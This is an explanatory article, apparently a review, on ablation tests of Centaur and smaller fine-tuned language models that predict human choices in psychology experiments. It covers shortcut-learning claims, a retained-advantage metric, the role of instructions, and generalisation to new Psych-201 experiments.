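Here *C*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the participant's next choice and *I* is the instruction. *S* is the stimuli the participant has seen, including those in the current trial. *F* is the feedback after each earlier choice, and *C*<sub>1:*t*</sub> is the earlier choices.

The strongest form of the accusation of shortcut learning is that the model uses only the past choices and could ignore the other three channels without performing worse. A weaker form is that the model uses the regular layout of the trials to find its place but doesn't use their content.

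To test the weaker form, Oh and Gobet kept the layout and masked the details. "You get a tree with level 4 of leafiness and level 1 of branchiness" became "You see a tree", and the number of points became "some points". They also replaced the instruction with a line naming the allowed keys. They then removed the trials too, leaving only that line and the past choices.

They trained fourteen models of their own on Psych-101, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and used eight of them for these tests. For each experiment they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

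*R* = (ln *k* − score with the damaged prompt) / (ln *k* − score with the full prompt),

where *k* is the number of possible responses and ln *k* is the score for guessing. *R* is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. It is negative if the model does worse.

The table gives the average over 27 experiments for the eight models. The last column gives Centaur's median over the same experiments, calculated from the scores Oh and Gobet report for each experiment.

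| What remains in the prompt | Eight smaller models, average *R* | Centaur, median *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instruction | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| List of keys, trials with details masked, past choices | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| List of keys and past choices | −0.26 | 0.25 |

The smaller models lost 16% of what they had learned when only the instruction was removed, and far more when the details were masked. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the past choices nor the layout of the trials is enough to explain the models' performance, so they reject both forms of the shortcut hypothesis.

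Their summary says that masking stimuli and feedback destroys 75.7% of the learned information, but the figure is masking's share of the total loss between the full prompt and the most damaged one. The instruction accounts for 12.5% and the layout for 11.7%. The total loss is greater than everything the models had learned, so masking's share of it amounts to a drop of 0.96 in *R*.

### What the negative scores mean

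Losing information alone should only reduce a model to guessing, so something else must cause a negative *R*. The masked prompts for one group of tasks show the cause.

In these tasks, the participant chooses a spaceship to travel to a planet. A normal trial might offer spaceships D and M, and a later one V and X. The masked version says only "You are presented with spaceships", and its opening line lists all four keys, so a model cannot tell which two are on offer. Guessing among four keys scores 1.39, but the chance baseline in *R* is guessing between two, which scores 0.69. Centaur scored 1.18 on one of these tasks with the details masked. This counts as much worse than chance, although it is better than guessing among all four keys.

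The formula can also exaggerate a loss. On a task about learning which symbols bring rewards, the smaller models beat guessing by only about 0.2 nats with the full prompt. Oh and Gobet note that dividing by such a small number turns modest differences into huge ones. Centaur's *R* on this task was about −7 after masking, which alone lowered the average over 27 experiments by more than a quarter of a point.

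The median therefore differs from the average. In a typical experiment, Centaur kept nearly half of its advantage when the details were masked and about a quarter when it had only the keys and the past choices. The content of the trials still mattered much more than the instruction. But sequential habits and the layout of the trials contributed more than the averages suggest, so some of Xie and Zhu's criticism still holds.

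The order of removal also matters. If the instruction and the trial descriptions each reveal the task completely, performance drops only when the second of them is removed, so the whole drop is attributed to whichever is removed last. Oh and Gobet always removed the instruction first, while the descriptions were still there to replace it. Their 12.5% therefore measures what the instruction adds to an otherwise complete record, and the instruction could add more to a prompt with fewer clues.

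### Ignoring the instruction without ignoring the task

Both teams found that Centaur relies surprisingly little on its instruction. They disagree about what else it could be using, and the gardening task shows how their positions are compatible. The task's instruction explains that trees differ in leafiness and branchiness, that the participant can accept or reject each one, and that the aim is to earn points. A typical trial then describes a tree and a garden, gives the key the participant pressed, and adds that they "would have gotten 50 points" by planting it. After a few such trials, the instruction is redundant. A model that never used it could otherwise still be doing the task, by working out which trees this participant has learned to plant.

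Oh and Gobet's results for individual experiments support this reading, because Centaur's score worsened most when the trials did not supply the information in the missing instruction. In one experiment, participants travel through an imaginary subway. The instruction gives the key for each compass direction and the key that confirms arrival. The trials list the neighbouring stations in each direction and the key pressed, but not what the keys mean. Without the instruction, Centaur's score rose from 1.16 to 1.46 (lower is better). Guessing scores 1.61, so Centaur lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. In two versions of the slot-machine task that Binz and colleagues had simulated, each trial gives the machine and the payout, and removing the instruction left the score unchanged to two decimal places.

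Unfamiliarity can't easily explain this contrast, because all of the prompts lacked the opening used throughout Centaur's training, yet only some of the scores fell. The missing list of keys may partly explain the contrast. On a gambling task with four decks of cards, the smaller models did better when Oh and Gobet masked the details and named the keys (*R* of 0.87) than when they removed only the instruction (0.63). Oh and Gobet suggest another cause, that a model given full trials without their instruction may treat them as part of the wrong task.

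They also shuffled the order of past trials 50 times at random, to check whether their models used past trials in a way that suited the task. In one experiment, participants pick the odd one out of three objects, and each trial is independent of the others. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed with the order. In another, participants choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Here the predictions did change with the order, as they should. A model that only continued a pattern of key presses would have been sensitive to order in both experiments. Because there was only one experiment of each kind, this is more of an illustration than a general finding.

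Language models can also predict human choices well without training on Psych-101 if they are given information about the task. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models retrieved descriptions of the spaceship task and found that they predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Some of the differences were not statistically significant. They argue that predicting human choices is therefore poor evidence that a model thinks as humans do, since very different mechanisms can produce the same output. Orr and colleagues make the related objection that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition. Oh and Gobet agree that such models explain nothing about how people choose, but would use them to estimate how predictable behaviour is in a given task, and so how much a proper theory still has to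 explain.

A model could understand every instruction and still reach its predictions in a way that no person does, so whether Centaur understands its instructions is a separate question from whether it resembles a human mind.

### Experiments that the models had not seen

If familiar trials make the instruction redundant, the instruction should matter more in a new kind of experiment. Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 such experiments from a later collection, Psych-201, with the prompts intact.

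On the familiar experiments, the eight models performed almost equally well. Their average scores ran from 0.509 to 0.537, a spread of 0.028 nats, although the largest had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. On the new experiments, larger models were clearly better, and the scores ran from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread of 0.244 nats.

The two spreads come from different tasks, and a few of the new tasks require answers on a long numerical scale, which widens the range of scores. But the contrast remains when scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0% and perfect prediction is 100%. The eight small models then scored 45% to 48% on familiar experiments and 26% to 45% on new ones. Centaur scored 46% on the new ones, barely more than the best small model.

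Fine-tuning also helped less on the new experiments. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best untuned model in the study, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Much of what the models had gained from Psych-101 evidently applied only to the kinds of experiment it contains.

One of the new experiments was a Stroop task, in which the participant must respond to one feature of a stimulus and ignore a conflicting one. The smallest Llama-based model scored 0.85, not far from the 1.10 for guessing, while Centaur and the largest Qwen-based model scored 0.15. The smallest model may not have identified from the prompt which feature to respond to. If so, the familiar experiments had hidden its difficulty with reading the task.

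Oh and Gobet ran their ablations only on experiments from Psych-101, so this remains a guess. Removing the instructions from the new experiments would test it directly. If the larger models then lost their advantage, that would be good evidence that they had been using the instructions. If they kept it, they must have been inferring the task from the trials, as Centaur seems to do in the garden experiment.
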